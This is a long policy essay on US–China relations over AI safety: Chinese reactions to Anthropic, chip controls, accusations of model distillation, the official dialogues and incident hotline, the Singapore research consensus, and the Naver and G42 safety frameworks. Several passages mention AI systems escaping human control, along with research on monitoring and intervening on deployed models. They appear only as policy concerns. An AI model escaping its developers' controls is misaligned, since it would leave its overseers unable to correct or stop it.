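The most popular response was a personal blog post that Liu Shengyu published the day after Amodei's essay. Liu is a DeepSeek researcher who writes the low-level programs that make chips run a model efficiently. ChinaTalk's Irene Zhang reports that he thought AI might lead either to communism, with a much better life for everyone, or to the world of the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, in which a few technology companies control most resources. He expected Anthropic to bring about the second. He wrote that letting the company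 control the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies.

The comparison is grotesque, but Liu was not complacent about AI. He expected it to match his own work within a year, and he compared his industry to an arms race in which people were "fixated on destroying themselves". He kept working because other companies would go ahead anyway, a reason many people at American AI companies also give. But his main fear was that a few companies would control AI, so he wanted to give everyone the best models. Many in the safety community think that would make the technology more dangerous.

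Liu spoke for himself, and DeepSeek neither endorsed his post nor asked him to remove it. The business outlets Huxiu and 36Kr and the state-owned Yicai covered the post sympathetically. Readers on his blog, on Zhihu and on the social network Xiaohongshu overwhelmingly agreed with him, and some called Anthropic "techno-fascist". These readers were mostly technology enthusiasts who chose to comment. The platforms also censor, and Liu cut short his thoughts on communism because he worried about the censors. The comments are good evidence that contempt for Anthropic was common among Chinese technologists online, but not that most Chinese AI researchers shared it.

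The anger also predated the essay. In January 2025, just after DeepSeek's R1 model had shaken American markets, Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* called chip restrictions "even more existentially important" than before. Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible* describes the reaction in WeChat groups used by leading Chinese engineers and investors. Many accepted part of his analysis but thought it small-minded. One wrote that "blowing out someone else's candle won't make yours shine any brighter".

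Zhang thinks many Chinese readers cannot believe that Amodei means what he says. That summer she told a Chinese acquaintance who had worked around AI for years that Amodei believes in democracy, expects AI to bring enormous power, and so wants democracies to have it first. The man was baffled and asked if there was really nothing else. In her account, political analysts in Beijing read the same American blogs and papers as people in Washington but look for the financial interest or the coordinated plan behind them, and often miss that the writers are sincere and disagree with one another.

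Distrust only partly explains the cool reception. Executives and investors at leading Chinese AI companies told Olcott and colleagues that there was hardly any serious discussion of catastrophic risk at those companies. One executive said that DeepSeek and Moonshot hoped to build artificial general intelligence but assumed that an American company would get there first and have to answer the ethical questions. The sources were few and anonymous, but their accounts match what visitors to Chinese laboratories had heard in May. A more tactful essay would probably have pleased Xiao but done little to persuade people who were not thinking about the problem.

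### The community's part in chip controls

Chinese analysts can find a link between AI safety and American efforts to contain China. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. In 2020 Saif Khan of CSET and Carrick Flynn recommended that the United States and its allies restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, so that it would stay dependent on democracies for advanced chips. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of both the equipment and the most advanced chips.

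Tarun Chhabra worked at CSET, then on technology policy in Biden's White House, and later for Anthropic. In written testimony to the Senate, Chhabra (2025) said that China was investing heavily in energy, talent and computing power, and that it "meaningfully lags only on compute".

The community deserves some credit, or blame, for the controls because it paid for expertise that American officials used. But the first Trump administration had begun cutting off the Chinese telecoms company Huawei in 2019, before CSET had published much, and many people in Washington wanted to keep advanced chips from the Chinese military for reasons unrelated to runaway AI. The United States would probably have restricted chips without Open Philanthropy, though perhaps later or less precisely.

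Distillation has since become almost as large a grievance. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable model to develop its K3 model. Amodei argued in a blog post that month that distillation lets China build better models than its chips would otherwise allow, according to NDTV's *Anthropic CEO's Stark Warning About China*. He thought it could bring Chinese companies within a few months of American ones but not past them. In September the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models.

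China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation. Developers do often use their own large models to train smaller ones, but the American complaint is about doing this covertly with somebody else's model. To Chinese engineers, the accusation also implies that they could not have succeeded on their own. According to the rebuttal that spread in those WeChat groups in 2025, DeepSeek could have reached similar results without any OpenAI data.

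### Should America try to keep its lead?

Anthropic made the strongest case for an American lead in a paper published in May 2026, which imagined two versions of 2028. In one, America has tightened export controls and stopped distillation, and democracies set the rules for AI. In the other, it has done neither and Chinese companies have caught up. Anthropic thought cooperation with China on safety was more likely in the first, since a comfortable lead would let America slow down and give China more reason to accept a deal.

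Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agrees that America should not stop while China continues, but he doubts that a large lead would make anyone safer. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to artificial general intelligence, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. He also finds a contradiction in Amodei's essay. Amodei warns that AI may escape human control, but when he writes about China he assumes that the same systems will obey whichever government owns them.

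Scott Alexander, one of the best-known rationalist writers, wants America to adopt AI safety rules and stay ahead of China. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten in late 2025, he estimated that America had ten times as much computing power as China, worth one or two years of progress. He thought safety rules would have so little effect by comparison that he was not sure they would slow America down at all, and that keeping the advantage in chips mattered far more.

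Zvi Mowshowitz, another writer in the community, also supports chip restrictions, as Alexander does. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he backed the three chip bills that Amodei wanted Congress to pass, but thought Amodei exaggerated the danger that China would overtake a slower America. Earlier, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, he had objected to Amodei's "aggressively adversarial framing" and broadly agreed with Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, and with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who had criticised Amodei for treating the race as inevitable. So people in the community who support the same export controls may disagree about whether to describe China as an enemy.

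Describing China negatively may itself make cooperation less likely. *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a letter in The Straits Times by a freelance policy adviser, cites research finding that people become less willing to cooperate against a common threat when they hear a rival described negatively. The adviser admits that the research was about the public and not about leaders.

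### Does talk of a race create one?

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen thought China was content to follow, copying what American laboratories had shown to work. If Americans began an all-out race to beat China, he argued, they might create the competitor they feared. Larks (2024) reposted his argument for effective altruists in November 2024, in *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy*.

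Two months later DeepSeek released R1, and many people thought Gwern's argument looked much weaker. China had also made leadership in AI by 2030 an official goal back in 2017, long before Amodei wrote about chips. But a company can follow very fast without trying to reach superintelligence first. Alexander still described China's strategy as "fast follow" a year later, and the executive who said in 2026 that Chinese developers expected Americans to arrive first was describing much the same approach.

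DeepSeek also led to an argument on LessWrong about the community's own forecasts. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* collected confident statements that China lacked the resources or the desire to compete. For example, Connor Leahy, a safety campaigner who co-founded the London company Conjecture, said on a 2023 podcast that there was "no appreciable risk" from non-Western countries. The post's author accused the community of failing to update its beliefs, something it prides itself on doing, and pointed out that many people had used the same assumption to argue that the West could safely pause AI development.

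Leahy replied that he had been right when he said it, because only American companies were racing then, and that their talk had since brought in others. This is close to Gwern's argument. Another commenter said that China still had far fewer chips and was following quickly, as everyone had expected. The journalist Garrison Lovely said R1 had not advanced the frontier of AI. But he thought that it had made the Communist Party more interested in artificial general intelligence and that some of Gwern's analysis had not held up well.

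The discussion soon became a quarrel about the author's manners. It was also not a fair test, because the author chose the quotations. Still, some prominent members had clearly underestimated Chinese companies. DeepSeek's releases could not show whether those members had also misjudged China's willingness to slow down.

### Slowing down together, or alone

Some members of the community would prefer an international agreement to an American lead. Ryan Greenblatt of the safety organisation Redwood Research has set out four plans for handling misaligned AI. The first depends on a strong international agreement to slow down, and the second on America using a secure lead to gain time. According to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), Amodei told CBS that America and China might one day set "a speed limit on the rate of AI progress", but that it would be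 very difficult.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, replied that China had already rejected a slowdown. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he said. Verifying a slowdown is hard because training happens inside data centres that look much the same from outside whatever they are doing. Amodei's embedded evaluators could check a company from the inside, but a Chinese laboratory would probably refuse to admit METR, just as Anthropic would probably refuse to admit inspectors from Beijing. The Chinese and Western scientists who met in Venice in 2024 had asked for research on this problem. Yuyuantantian, an account linked to Chinese state media, said America must first show that safety rules bind American companies.

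America could meet that condition without waiting for China, and several writers now argue that it could do so without losing its lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models, methods and products. If American companies held each new model back for six months of testing, Chinese companies would have to wait longer to learn from it, so the gap might barely change. Limiting American companies' computing power would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it.

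The estimate is uncertain because nobody has tried such a slowdown, and it depends partly on China remaining short of chips. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* presents a similar argument, aimed at people who think America would lose too much by slowing down, and estimates that America has roughly 16 times China's computing power. An American slowdown of this kind would not require a treaty or trust, but it would leave in place the restrictions that Jiang wants lifted.

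## How do American politics and US–China relations limit contact?

American law lets people discuss AI risk with Chinese colleagues but makes joint work harder, and American politics has made such contact riskier for the people involved. The two governments held no official talks on AI for more than two years, until September 2026. When staff of Concordia AI visited the United States that October, the American researchers they met particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down advanced AI if the United States did the same. Concordia could describe the debate in Beijing but could not answer for the Chinese government.

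### Concordia's visit

The delegation briefed technical staff and other employees at OpenAI's headquarters on how China approaches AI safety, according to Maxwell, citing Politico. It also met technology companies in New York and Washington, and appeared at an invitation-only AI conference in Berkeley and at events around the United Nations General Assembly. Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse, had already consulted for OpenAI and wrote the Chinese version of its charter, according to GovAI. Google DeepMind has also taken part in discussions that Concordia hosted.

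Tse and his colleague Kwan Yee Ng said the meetings covered Chinese research, safety concerns, and whether countries could coordinate a slowdown of the most powerful systems. Ng said the Americans also asked how seriously Chinese companies and researchers took the risks.

The prospects for a slowdown in AI development are probably poor. Chan (2026) explains in *China is scared of AI* that Chinese companies are working on AI that can improve itself, but they are short of computing power and think such systems are still far from taking off. Companies that are trying to catch up and expect no crisis soon have little reason to slow down. Chan thinks cooperation could start by addressing cyberattacks and runaway systems, which worry people in both countries.

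Politico published its report at an awkward time, on 18 November, two days after the Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. The United States and nine allies had just signed the San Francisco Declaration, an agreement to secure the AI supply chain against China. The administration was also considering whether to require American companies to disclose publicly their use of Chinese models. Two Republican lawmakers, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, had reportedly begun investigating companies' use of Chinese AI. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service.

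These measures cover chips and software, not visits by safety researchers. Still, an American company following the news that week could reasonably conclude that it might soon have to explain any connection to China.

### What the rules forbid

Visa restrictions prevent some meetings. A proclamation that President Trump signed in 2020 bars many Chinese graduate students and researchers who have studied or worked at institutions that the US government links to China's military. In May 2025 Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, threatened to revoke the visas of Chinese students in sensitive fields, but Trump later said he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students. Such reversals make it hard for a student in Beijing to plan a year at an American research group.

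China also limits travel. Academics at public universities usually need their employer's permission to go abroad, and The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States.

The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts what Americans can send to certain foreign institutions. The department added Zhipu AI in January 2025 and the Beijing laboratory BAAI in March, a month after BAAI helped launch CnAISDA. The department said both were helping China's military, which they denied. An American now needs a licence to send either of them goods, software or technology covered by export rules, and the department normally refuses applications.

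The rules do not cover published research or ordinary conversation. A researcher in Berkeley can read a BAAI paper, cite it and argue about it with its authors. Sharing unpublished code or giving technical help is riskier, even inside the United States, because giving controlled technology to a Chinese student in California can count as exporting it to China.

Organisations sometimes go further than the law requires. When the US government put the telecoms company Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019, the engineering society IEEE stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers. It reversed the decision within days, after the government clarified the rules.

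American AI companies have also closed their products to China. OpenAI cut off developers there in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they operate. A Chinese researcher who wants to study how well the best-protected models resist attack may therefore need a foreign partner or a way around the restrictions. Concordia has still published test results for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so the restrictions do not prevent all testing. In 2026 American companies began giving only selected partners access to their models' strongest hacking abilities, and researchers in China are unlikely to be among them.

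The chip rule of 16 November could affect safety research more directly. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that the rule restricts remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. It covers data centres outside China where Chinese organisations rent computing power. Safety researchers need computing power to train small test models and run evaluations, so a rule meant to slow Chinese AI could slow their work too.

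The effect of career risk on American researchers is harder to measure, because nobody can count the papers and meetings they have given up to avoid it. Under the China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, the Justice Department charged several scientists with hiding their Chinese connections. Prosecutors had Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT, arrested in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later. A researcher who remembers his case may decide against a joint paper with a Beijing laboratory even if it would be legal.

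### The attacks on effective altruism

The Trump administration and its allies now attack effective altruism itself, which is another problem for people with ties to the movement. AFP collected some of the insults in a report that Khaleej Times carried in November 2026. A White House memo accused effective altruists of putting "shrimp over families", apparently a reference to their work on animal welfare. The New York Post called the movement a "wacky cult", and the Daily Caller, a conservative website, wrote of an "AI Doomsday Cartel". David Sacks, the Trump adviser who said China had already rejected a slowdown, placed groups linked to effective altruism in a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wants tougher regulation.

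Some of this has a factual basis, since the movement's donors do pay for work on AI safety and policy, and publish many of the grants. "Cult" and "cartel" are insults, and "cartel" suggests central control over a movement that has no leader. The critics in AFP's report attack the movement over alarmism and domestic regulation, and none of them accuses it of serving China. The investigation that Garbarino and Moolenaar reportedly opened does concern China, but it is into American companies that use Chinese models.

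Many people in the community want to slow AI down, and in October some of them discussed a slowdown with visitors from Beijing. A critic who thinks the United States is in a race it must win could see that as helping China. An organisation that depends on political goodwill in Washington therefore has reason to avoid work on China or to keep quiet about it. Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism prefers to be more open, because he thinks the attacks have made people curious about the movement.

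### Geneva and after

Officials have authority that visiting researchers lack, but have rarely used it. In November 2023 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed near San Francisco that their governments should discuss AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American side planned to explain how it managed AI risks and to complain about Chinese uses of AI that it saw as threats to American security. It did not want technical cooperation, according to The Decoder's *US and China to hold AI safety talks*.

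The meeting went badly. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. The two sides issued no joint statement, though China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) reports that both said they were satisfied to have talked.

Only two months earlier, the organisers of the scientists' dialogue in Beijing had reported that senior Chinese officials welcomed its red lines. If that report was accurate, the delegation in Geneva did not share the officials' enthusiasm.

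Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that the delegation took this attitude because the Chinese thought loss of control had little to do with how they were using AI, and because they tended to see any American proposal to limit a technology as "a trap". Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, is more suspicious and doubts Chinese claims to have little interest in artificial general intelligence.

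Meeting in Peru in November 2024, Biden and Xi reached a narrow agreement that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan called the agreement "a breaking of the seal". He urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks but found it uninterested.

In April 2026, the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the American and Chinese governments, and American officials began discussing an emergency channel for AI. Aalok Mehta, who runs an AI centre at a Washington think tank, said in May that there was "almost no support from U.S. policymakers" for formal talks with China. But Trump and Xi agreed to start a dialogue at their summit in Beijing that month.

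Then nothing official happened for four months, and the contact that did take place was not promising. Olcott and colleagues report that in July an American commerce official used a meeting in Chengdu to complain to China's internet regulator about distillation. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former American diplomat, writes that unrelated disputes derailed some earlier efforts and describes the others as "energetic airings of grievances".

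### A dialogue and a hotline

The first official AI talks of Trump's second term took place in September 2026, when the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York. China's commerce ministry said the talks were part of the two countries' regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). These consultations are held often, but the officials who lead them also negotiate tariffs, so a trade dispute could delay talks on AI safety.

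On 25 September, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, while China's State Council called it the "AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

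Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, points out that Bessent's proposal for the channel resembled what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, requested at the UN Security Council the same week. The similarity is weak evidence of the safety community's influence, because American and Chinese leaders had already discussed an emergency line in 2023, and the Los Angeles Times attributes its revival to alarm about Mythos. Anthropic built Mythos, but governments would have worried about a new weapon whatever its makers believed.

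Trump was also saying the opposite in public. Hours before his meeting with Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", referring to the Justice Department.

The incident channel had no start date when the White House announced it. The Greek technology site InfoCom noted that the governments had not said which incidents would justify using it or what information they would share. A model that escapes a laboratory's controls might qualify, or the governments might reserve the channel for attacks on power stations.

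Even with clear rules, a government might prefer to stay silent about a serious AI accident. Trivium analyst Kendra Schaefer discussed this problem on the Trivium China Podcast. China's handling of Covid suggests that after such an accident it would close itself off before explaining what had happened. An American administration would also have reasons to hide an embarrassing failure from its main rival.

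Bessent had more practical plans by November. He expected the two sides to exchange good methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is close to what the community has long wanted governments to do.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. That would go beyond the nuclear agreement, but no written statement from the talks includes the promise, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Without a written text, neither side can easily show that the other has broken the agreement.

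The next day Trump said the two countries could work together on safeguards. He also said, "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). A government that believes this will find it hard to accept any safeguard that slows it down.

UDN reported that the governments had fixed the next official round for 27 November. It remains unconfirmed whether that meeting took place.

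### What scientists can discuss

Diplomats call meetings between people who do not represent their governments "track two". The International Dialogues on AI Safety are the best-known example in this field. They continued after the official talks stopped, and three of the five meetings took place between the Geneva talks and Bessent's talks with He.

A scientist at such a meeting can admit that a safety method does not work, or change her mind, without altering her country's position, whereas an official must follow instructions and consider the consequences of each concession. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is an American think tank with roots in effective altruism. Its *International AI Safety Dialogues*, written before the 2023 Bletchley summit, accepts that meetings between governments will involve a good deal of negotiation, but calls for safety dialogues to have a "truth-seeking"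 spirit instead.

Unofficial groups can also find out where agreement is possible before governments commit themselves. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, looks for subjects on which the two countries already have much in common. Chinese think tanks and technology companies held informal talks with Americans in the weeks before the September summit. Participants told Olcott and colleagues that both sides worried about extremely powerful systems escaping control, but that the race between their countries made it harder to agree on limits.

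In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao Qian (2026) argues for practical cooperation alongside competition. Neither country shows much sign of trusting the other, but she did not think they had to before they could cooperate. Nine days after she wrote this, Amodei's essay disappointed her.

Track-two dialogues cannot deliver what the Americans were asking Concordia about. Professors cannot commit China to slowing down, inspect a data centre or order a company to delay a model. Their agreements matter only if officials or companies later act on them. The scientists behind CnAISDA had some success in getting officials to act, but they had good connections in Beijing and were asking for something the government already had reasons to want.

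The attacks on effective altruism have also complicated funding. IAPS advised organisers to seek non-partisan money, so that no dialogue would seem to favour the United States or China. Much of the community's money once looked suitable, but a grant from Coefficient Giving now comes from a movement the White House has attacked, and Beijing may still see it as American. The Packard Foundation, which supports the scientists' dialogues and has no link to effective altruism, is easier to defend in Washington.

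### Does contact help Beijing?

The objection to AI talks with China is that China gains more from them than the world gains in safety. The Los Angeles Times suggests the talks could follow a familiar pattern, in which Beijing says it is behind, asks for special treatment and gets it. The paper's examples are China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the Obama administration's negotiations over hacking. Both ended in agreements that many in Washington now think harmed American companies. In AI, the obvious concession would be looser controls on chips.

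A related worry is that Beijing uses talks to buy time. Kuo Yu-jen, a political scientist in Taiwan, said of the three Trump–Xi summits in 2026 that Xi's goal was "to keep dragging things out and keep talking" (quoted in Head Topics, *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*). He was discussing relations in general, not AI specifically. On AI, the United States has kept tightening its chip rules during the talks, including in the week of the Shenzhen summit, so dialogue has not yet won Beijing much on the issue it raised in Geneva.

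Some former American officials think dialogue helps their own side. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the embassy in Beijing, said talks let Washington see where Chinese AI is going and where it is failing (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). She also spoke of learning about China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. This argument may persuade a sceptical senator, but it would also confirm the suspicions that cautious people in Beijing already have about American invitations.

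The worry about concessions applies much less to track two, because scientists cannot relax export controls. Their meetings could leak useful knowledge, but the risk depends on the subject. A detailed account of how a model broke into a computer network might help someone build a better hacking tool. General testing methods are safer to discuss because many are already public, including Inspect, the British program that Shanghai AI Laboratory uses.

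## How far does the influence reach in the rest of Asia and the Gulf?

Chinese and American AI researchers who have trouble visiting each other's countries can still meet in Singapore. Its government is on good terms with both countries, and since 2025 it has brought researchers from both together each year to agree on what AI safety research should cover. The safety community has also influenced two AI companies, Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. Both have published the kind of safety framework that Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not. Japan and India have safety institutes, but India's government shows much less interest in the dangers that worry the community most.

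### Agreeing on what to study

The first Singapore meeting took place on 26 April 2025, about ten weeks after the Paris summit. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told Euronews (2025) that Paris had "left a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety". More than 100 people from 11 countries came to Singapore, and less than two weeks later the organisers published a list of research priorities.

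A committee of eight wrote the first draft. It included Tegmark, Xue Lan of Tsinghua, and three of the four scientists who had convened the first IDAIS meeting (Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin). Participants then commented over several rounds. The result, by Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, covers three areas:

- **Risk assessment** means finding out how likely and how severe a harm is. It includes tests for dangerous capabilities and for loss of control, and secure ways for outsiders to examine a model without being able to steal it.
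- **Development** means specifying what a system should do, building it to do that, and verifying that it does.
- **Control** means watching a system after its release and intervening when something goes wrong. It also covers preparing society for AI's effects.

Chinese contributors came from Tsinghua, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI. American contributors came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, and from the community's own organisations, including METR, Redwood Research and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. A BAAI researcher contributed alongside people from OpenAI even though the US government had put BAAI on its Entity List a month earlier.

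The drafters made agreement easier by leaving out AI policy and looking for "areas of mutual interest", meaning research that developers would want to share even with competitors. They compared this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete to sell aircraft but exchange safety information. For example, explaining how to check whether a model meets its specification does little to help a rival build a better one. The same features limit the document's importance, since no contributor had to pay for the research or act on its results, and all of them spoke for themselves, not their employers.

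The community clearly influenced the content. The document draws on earlier research agendas from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, but it also draws on the international scientific report and work by the American standards agency. Singapore's government, however, had its own reasons for organising the meeting. Officials from its technology and media regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), helped write the document, which presents safety as a way to give companies "maximal space for innovation". In *Strengthening global AI safety*, IMDA officials described the document as a response to worries that AI was advancing faster than people's ability to evaluate it.

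Singapore held a second meeting in May 2026, and this time the community had a larger part in running it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists staff of Concordia AI and the Future of Life Institute in the secretariat alongside Singaporean officials. Brian Tse, Andrew Yao and Zhou Bowen joined Tegmark on the steering committee, and Jaan Tallinn also contributed.

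More surprisingly, employees of Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group did too. The Chinese contributors in 2025 had come mostly from universities and state-backed laboratories, which do not decide when companies such as Alibaba release models. The employees' involvement does not commit their companies to anything, but it shows that the discussion had reached people inside them.

The 2026 document has a fourth area, societal resilience, because a growing number of incidents had shown that developers could not prevent every harm. This research includes ways to patch vulnerable software faster and to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Bengio and colleagues also added a companion report with ten principles for managing AI agents, including that people should be able to interrupt them.

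### Why open an office in Singapore?

Community organisations have also begun to settle in Singapore. The Singapore AI Safety Hub is a shared workspace and events venue much like Constellation in Berkeley, the model for Tsinghua's hub. Speakers at its launch party came from FAR.AI, Truthful AI, Apart Research and The Future Society. FAR.AI, an American group that tests models' safeguards, opened its first foreign office in Singapore as its base for Asia. Concordia, which also has an office there, held an IMDA-supported workshop on the 2025 priorities with the Safe AI Forum and the Singapore hub, according to the invitation to the *Singapore Consensus on AI Safety Priorities*.

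FAR.AI's announcement, *FAR.AI establishes first international office in Singapore*, gives practical research and collaboration across sectors as its reasons. Groups that work with China have further reasons to choose Singapore. Chinese citizens have been able to make short visits without a visa since 2024, and many people in Singapore speak both English and Mandarin. A foreign-funded group can hire staff there without the police supervision it would face in Beijing. A Chinese university may also find it easier to approve a trip to a conference held by Singapore's government than a trip to one in California.

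An office in Singapore solves only some of the problems, because China's Overseas NGO Law still covers money sent from there to researchers in Beijing, and American export rules still apply.

Singapore has reached the third level of influence, lasting institutions, although the community is only partly responsible. The country has a national AI safety institute that works with the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. Singapore AISI's *About us* describes the centre as the national leader in research on trust technologies, a much broader subject than catastrophic risk, and the state's National Research Foundation funds the centre. The community contributed more to the annual meeting, but it has been held only twice.

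### Two companies with frameworks

The community's influence on companies is clearest in South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Five of the 16 companies that promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish a safety framework came from Asia or the Gulf: Zhipu, Samsung, Naver, G42 and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. By METR's count in December 2025, only Naver and G42 of the five had published one.

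Naver runs South Korea's leading search engine and develops the HyperCLOVA X language models. G42 is an Abu Dhabi technology group whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the two companies' safety frameworks with ten others. METR looks for nine elements, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, protection against theft of a model's weights, and conditions for halting development.

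In METR's comparison, the only frameworks with all nine are those of G42, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Naver's first framework has five, and only the Canadian company Cohere's has fewer. Naver published a second version in July 2026, after the comparison.

| | Naver, 2024 | G42, 2025 | Naver, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | None | Help with biological weapons; offensive hacking | None |
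| Tests | Every three months, or sooner if performance rises sixfold | Repeated throughout a model's life, with an effort to find its full capabilities | Before launch for high-impact services in sensitive fields; continuing afterwards |
| Protection of weights | Not covered | Four levels, the top two meant to resist theft backed by a state | Not covered |
| Conditions for halting | Withholds unsafe systems from release, but does not promise to stop development | Restricts release or pauses development if safeguards fall short | None stated |

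G42's biological threshold is specific enough to test. A model crosses the threshold if it would enable someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon, or would help to design a new and much more damaging one. The company must then apply stronger safeguards. It must restrict the model's release if it cannot protect users and the public well enough, and pause work on making the model more capable if it cannot protect the weights. G42's *Frontier AI Safety Framework*, a summary on the company's website, lists open release as an option only at the lowest security level, for models with no significant risks.

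Neither company wrote a rigorous policy on losing control of AI, the community's central fear. G42 announced that its thresholds covered "autonomous decision-making risks", but its initial list has only biology and hacking, though it may add autonomous operation later. Naver's *AI Safety Framework (ASF)* (2024) did cover loss of control, which it defined as AI "causing severe disempowerment of the human species", wording that could have come from a LessWrong essay. But Naver did not say what test result would count as a warning.

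### Who influenced Naver and G42?

When G42 announced the framework in February 2025, it said that METR and SaferAI had supported the work. SaferAI is a French non-profit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, and its founder, Siméon Campos, has written about these policies on LessWrong. G42 therefore had direct contact with community organisations before it released a policy with every element on METR's list. This is the best-documented case in the region of the community shaping a company's written commitments.

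G42 also had a commercial reason to want such a policy. It needs American permission to import the most advanced chips, and American officials had worried about its links to Chinese companies. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under an arrangement that the American and Emirati governments supported. A promise to protect model weights from foreign states would reassure the American side. Even without METR and SaferAI, G42 would probably have published something to show it was trustworthy, but it might have said much less about biological weapons or pausing development.

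Naver did not name an outside adviser in either version of its framework, but the first version appears to borrow from the framework Google DeepMind had published a month earlier. DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of further improvement. Naver chose the same two numbers, using computing power as a rough measure of performance, and the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. The community's influence therefore probably reached Naver indirectly, through a large American company and the promise Naver had made in Seoul.

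### From paper to practice

It is much less clear whether either framework has affected a model. G42's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) appeared eight months after its framework and mostly describes committees and procedures. Independent teams test frontier models, and two committees must approve a model before launch. But some of this was very new. G42 had only recently set up its register of models, and its highest oversight council was "ready to actively engage". G42 had originally planned to take a year to set up and extend the safeguards, so it is unsurprising that the system was unfinished after eight months.

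G42 has also created an "X-Risks Leaderboard" for testing models' risks, according to Intelligent CIO Middle East. "X-risk" is the community's shorthand for existential risk. Comparing models on a leaderboard does not show whether G42 would withhold one.

In its 2024 framework, Naver gave examples of safety work on HyperCLOVA X, including Korean-language datasets for bias and sensitive questions, but reported no results from its quarterly tests for loss of control. Neither company is known to have delayed a model because of its framework, so both reach only the fourth level, written commitments.

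Naver has since moved away from the community's approach. Its *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) calls the first version a "beta" and shifts the focus from models to the services that use them. The new version protects people's lives and physical safety, their economic interests, and their right to be free from unfair discrimination. It sorts services by how sensitive their field is, how widely people use them and how much harm they might do. Naver says this approach builds on the misuse risks in the first version, but the new version no longer mentions loss of control. Neither version makes clear whether the 2024 rules still apply.

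One reason Naver changed its framework was South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. The Act has a category for "high-impact" AI, which Naver now uses in its own assessments. Another reason was that Naver combines its own models with other companies' in products such as a shopping agent, and a safe model can still cause harm in a badly designed product. Lee (2026) reported in *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services* that Naver presented the new version at an AI safety forum in Seoul.

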